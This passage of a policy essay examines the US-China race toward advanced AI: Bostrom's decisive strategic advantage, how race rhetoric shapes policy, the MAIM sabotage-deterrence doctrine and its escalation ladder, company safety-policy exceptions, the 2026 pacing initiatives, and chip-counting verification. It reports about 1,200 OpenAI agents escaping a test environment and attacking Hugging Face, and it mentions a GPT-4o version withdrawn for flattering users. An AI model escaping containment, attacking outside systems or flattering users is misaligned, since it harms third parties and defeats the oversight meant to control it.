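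An ordinary gap between rivals could still be decisive if progress speeds up near the end. In Bostrom's example, a project takes a year to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. It spends nine months reaching crossover, the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three months on the rest. A rival six months behind reaches crossover in month 15, when the leader has already had superintelligence for three months. The history in his table doesn't show whether progress would speed up this way, because none of the six technologies did much of the work of inventing its successor. A country with one intercontinental missile still needed people to design the next one, which gave its rival time to catch up.

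### Whether calling it a race makes it one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race could do harm whether or not there was one. They feared it would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. They also looked for descriptions of AI development that might encourage cooperation. They did not claim the talk was baseless. Firms were already competing for a small number of researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

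Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Transformer quotes him in a history of how American companies spread the story. The article draws on research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support. It reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. Contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, make a similar case. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises their argument as being that the phrase's accuracy matters less than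 its potential to become true.

There is a little direct evidence of how this happens. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for global dominance. It came out just before an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant remarked that the wording made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One remark doesn't prove much, but it describes a plausible way for American rhetoric to affect Chinese policy.

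The obvious reply is that the competition exists whatever anyone calls it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post", though it says other countries have no realistic chance of independence. The measured leads support Ferguson at least on the companies, which match each other's best models within about three months.

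Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, grants that this is a fair response, but she doubts that going fast is good for the competitors, even if they care only about themselves. People can run hard towards a prize that they would be better off without. Her doubt is about the pay-offs, so changing the vocabulary would not settle it. In RAND's model, going fast can be good or bad for the competitors, depending on how the danger compares with the advantage of being first. The word "race" is somewhat misleading here because it suggests that the question already has an answer.

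Claims about arms races have a poor record. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) accepted that China and Russia were real threats but noted how readily Americans announce new races in space, cyberspace or hypersonic weapons. The classic mistake began in November 1957, a month after Sputnik, when a secret report warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages, and Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In fact, the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, and the United States was ahead. The United States still built about a thousand missiles of a new type, and the Soviet Union later built up its own force in response.

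Observers can also underestimate a rival, as those who believed Soviet denials of a Moon programme learned in 1989. Better information ended the argument over the missile gap. By the autumn of 1961, American spy satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union to count its launch sites, which were too large to hide. Satellite images can also be used to count data centres, but they cannot show what the models inside can do.

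## Threats and agreements between rivals

Rivals find it hard to restrain one another when neither can see how capable the other's models are. A threat works only if everyone knows what would trigger it, and an agreement works only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it.

### Whether uncertainty or speed is more dangerous

In the volume RAND published with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Sarah Kreps and colleagues disagree about which part of the race to AGI is most dangerous. Kreps thinks it is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments expect something powerful but cannot tell how far a rival has got. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet leaders knew little about each other's capabilities and confronted each other over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Her reasoning starts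 from the security dilemma, in which a state arms to defend itself, its neighbour cannot tell that the weapons are defensive and assumes the worst, and both end up less safe.

Kreps concludes that faster progress could be safer, as long as governments can follow it through published test results, the size of computing centres and companies' disclosures about their models. She also hopes that AGI would help to prevent wars, for example by simulating how an adversary would react to a blockade. But her argument depends much more on openness than on speed, and she admits that a country may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. Speed would also shorten the dangerous period only if everyone could tell when it had ended, and the dispute between Jensen Huang and Gary Marcus suggests that they might not be able to.

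Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and he argued that companies were already cutting corners to get there. They had once held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they were describing outside tests that lasted days or weeks. Brundage grants that better procedures explain some of the change. If they explained all of it, he says, companies would be fixing more known faults before release, but OpenAI had recently had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. These few examples are telling, but they don't measure the effect of competition, because nobody knows how long the companies would have tested without it.

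The crises Brundage expects include a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other before anyone can intervene. A hotline between presidents would be too slow to stop it. Kreps could accept this and still want governments to publish more, so the two disagree mainly about whether anyone would still be willing to be open in a hurried race.

### What AGI could do and what leaders fear

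James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power conquer another. To escape retaliation, the attacker would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one launched in reply. Fearon points out that a first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it. Even without AGI, the defender could make the task harder by deploying decoys, cutting its launch systems off from outside networks or choosing a route of attack by tossing a coin. If missile defences became perfect, it could smuggle a bomb in, as traffickers smuggle drugs. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade, even though its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States.

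This is a good argument against a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, at least between nuclear powers and when the aim is conquest. It does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon also takes no position on AI that acts against everyone. He worries more about AGI helping small groups make biological weapons or spread propaganda.

Karl Mueller of RAND considers the possibility that a government strikes a rival's data centres, chip factories or researchers because it believes, whether or not it is right, that it will lose everything if the rival gets to AGI first. Mueller compares this to Japan's decision in 1941 to start a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. A potential victim can protect its facilities, threaten to retaliate or reassure the other side, but these measures conflict. A data centre that is easy to destroy may reassure a nervous rival, but it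 may also tempt the rival to attack. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, which may be impossible after a subtle cyberattack. The threat of retaliation may also fail to deter a state that is losing the race, because that state might willingly sacrifice its own AI industry to cripple a stronger one.

Mueller therefore advises the United States, while it is ahead, not to oversell AGI's military power. He adds that China might prefer to let American firms reach AGI first and then steal or copy the results, in which case an attack would destroy what China hoped to obtain.

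### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who also led *A Definition of AGI*, wants to turn the fear of attack into a system of restraint. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project, and that expectation should stop it from trying. The attacks could escalate in stages:

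- spying, to find out what the rival is building
- covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that the finished model disappoints
- open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply
- bombs or missiles aimed at the data centre
- wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI

To keep deterrence between rivals stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make the stages of escalation clear in advance, so that a small attack does not start a war. They also recommend that governments develop cyberweapons that can disable a dangerous project without bombs, build data centres far from cities, and agree to inspections, partly done by AI, to confirm that data centres are running only ordinary services.

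States have long sabotaged their rivals' weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear programme and, more recently, cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea, though North Korea still built nuclear weapons. The aim of MAIM is to make sabotage unnecessary, which requires each side to be able to sabotage the other and to see the other's work clearly enough.

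The main difficulty with threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is seeing how far the project has advanced. Nuclear deterrence depends on an unmistakable event, as Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, but a model can become dangerous without any visible change to the building it is in. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* accepts that states may be tempted to sabotage each other's projects, but objects that the red lines are unclear, that rivals cannot monitor them and that the threats may not be believable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes.

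Anthropic's dealings with METR show how hard it could be to tell whether a rival has crossed a red line. If the line were AI that doubles the speed of research, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed it, because METR's estimate ranged from well below double to well above it. METR had Anthropic's cooperation, whereas a foreign intelligence agency would have to rely on stolen documents, electricity use and rumors.

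Even fairly accurate intelligence would lead to many mistaken attacks if few projects had crossed the limit. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 projects have crossed it, and that an agency's warning signs appear in 90 per cent of those and in 10 per cent of the rest. The signs would then appear in 45 projects that had crossed the limit and 95 that had not. If the government attacked whenever it saw them, about two-thirds of its targets would have been within the limit. If states expected sabotage whether or not they complied, they would have little reason to comply.

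*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing, partly because deterrence would slow both sides down, but expects it to be temporary. If developers protect their projects so well that spies and hackers cannot reach them, bombing becomes the only remaining threat. Better protection against theft, which almost everyone recommends, could therefore make matters worse by removing the less violent options first.

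In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM by arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that governments would consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to agree on rules for it. This is persuasive if leaders expect superintelligence to be decisive. But a government that shares Fearon's doubts has little reason to risk a war over a data centre, and Mueller's advice to play down AGI would weaken the belief that the threat depends on.

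### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have tried promises instead of threats. OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful project that is close to AGI. This commitment is unusual because a rival's success triggers it. It binds only OpenAI, which also decides whether the rival is careful enough and close enough. No outsider has a formal role, so a company that wanted to avoid honouring such a promise would only need to doubt the rival's values.

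Safety policies describe what a company will do when its own models become dangerous, but they also contain exceptions that depend on what rivals do. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reserved the right to relax their safeguards if other developers had weaker ones. OpenAI's exception, from April 2025, applies if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would still keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

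Such a clause is sensible because if Birch has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, Alder protects hardly anybody by refusing to release a similar one. But when every careful company has this exception, the least careful company in the field strongly influences all their standards. The exception also gives each company a reason to believe the worst about its competitors.

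Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had pledged to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts much the same behaviour. Anthropic may seldom have such a lead, because American developers catch up with each other quickly. It also could not be sure of a lead without seeing its competitors' unreleased models.

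### The attempts of 2026

The subject became more urgent that July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from the closed environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training. This slowdown followed an accident rather than an agreement, and no competitor had promised to match it.

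The table compares the main proposals and commitments that followed.

| Initiative | Whom it binds | What triggers action | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | nobody | nothing yet, since the signatories want tools for later use | nobody |
| first step in Amodei's essay, 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own pledges | nothing, because access would be continuous | outside evaluators working inside each company |
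| US-China dialogue, 25 September | neither country accepted a limit on its AI | an incident, for the emergency channel | each government reports for itself |
| White House accord, 29 September | six American companies, voluntarily | calendar dates, set in December | an auditor hired by each company, and a committee of its board |

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their employers might be close to automating AI research, that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that the US government should support an international effort to build the means of slowing down together. They wanted people to have "the option to gain more time" (quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*), but did not ask for a pause.

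The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind, but their aims differed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. The signatures are therefore strong evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but much weaker evidence that they would accept any particular limit.

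Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", was more specific. He wanted companies to give safety research time to catch up, without halting development. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the first of his three steps would give independent evaluators such as METR the kind of continuing access to a company's systems that an employee has. The next two were coordination between companies and then between countries. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

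Embedded evaluators could make a later agreement possible because they would see unreleased models and research records, but they could not enforce it. Enforcement would need a rule about what happens when an evaluator finds that a company has crossed some line, and embedding evaluators does not create one. METR's experience with redactions also suggests that companies would want to control what evaluators could tell the public, and that competitors would want to know exactly what was left out.

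The American and Chinese governments announced their channel and a series of talks after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A channel for reporting incidents is still useful without a shared definition. If escaped agents from one country attack a power grid in the other, the first government can use it to explain that the attack was an accident, which addresses the kind of misreading that worries Kreps.

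Four days later, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. They agreed that they should monitor their models during training and use, give an internal team the power to verify the results, submit to an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical opinion piece, counts 308 words in the document and finds no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. It also claims that every signatory already had all four of these controls.

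The deadlines came out of a meeting between officials and the companies on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls to stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards should be in place, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That the companies needed time to hire auditors suggests that AI Central overstated how much they already had in place. The dates don't depend on how capable the models become, so a company could meet all of them without slowing the training of its next model.

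### What inspectors could check

A binding agreement would need better checks than these. Brundage would start with chips, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could record how each country uses its chips and try to reduce "dark compute", computing power that nobody has accounted for. Special hardware might also confirm what a chip has been doing without revealing a company's secrets.

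Inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a country's chips. Suppose a country has a million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second and do useful work 40 per cent of the time. If inspectors account for 95 per cent of them, the other 50,000 could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations in six months, three times the training threshold in China's proposed export controls. To keep a hidden training run below that threshold, inspectors would have to account for more than 98 per cent of the chips.

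A limit on computation would restrict developers less over time, because those behind the leaders learn to match old results with less computation. The parties would therefore have to keep lowering it. Brundage acknowledges that a country can use data centres abroad, and that knowing where chips are does not show what they are computing. Counting chips can reveal a very large training run, but it cannot show whether the result is human-level AI.

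To find that out, inspectors would need to examine the models. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think few governments would allow this. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology runs through the whole economy. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector who sees a model's algorithms, training data and uses may learn how the country's armed forces plan and where its companies have an advantage. For the same reason, they consider the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear one fundamentally flawed.

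### A cartel of states and firms

Vaynman and Volpe propose a narrower agreement among the leading states and companies, which they call an AI cartel. Its members would make military AI recognisable, for example by putting hidden identifying marks in it, running it on distinct chips or keeping it on separate networks. They would audit one another's military systems and sell the best military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. The proposal is modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict exports to outsiders and barred India from sensitive technology until 2008.

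Companies have joined similar schemes out of self-interest. Certified wood sells for more, and American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also do things that companies cannot. For example, 86 countries coordinate customs checks to keep diamonds from war zones off the market. Armed forces are large customers for AI, so they could require the identifying marks in their contracts.

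The proposal would make arms races easier to watch, much as the Outer Space Treaty limited what a state could gain by winning a race to the Moon, but it would not slow anyone's progress towards human-level AI. Vaynman and Volpe say it would work only if members cannot keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from it, the rules do not expose company secrets, and the first state to reach AGI cannot eliminate its rivals. A cartel therefore depends on AGI being less decisive than MAIM's supporters expect.

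Competition law is another obstacle, especially to an agreement about pace. The Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, applies to competitors that agree to restrict output or slow innovation, and a court could see a joint slowdown that way. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that the law protecting some joint research offers only partial protection. Companies would also face questions about their duties to shareholders, their trade secrets and private lawsuits. A company can slow down by itself without breaking competition law, but it then risks falling behind rivals that don't.

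Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce competition law, and also helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force. He has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors, according to AI Central. Congress could exempt pacing agreements from the Sherman Act, but it would have to specify which models they could cover and how far companies could coordinate their work. An American exemption would not bring in DeepSeek or Alibaba, which would need Beijing's consent.
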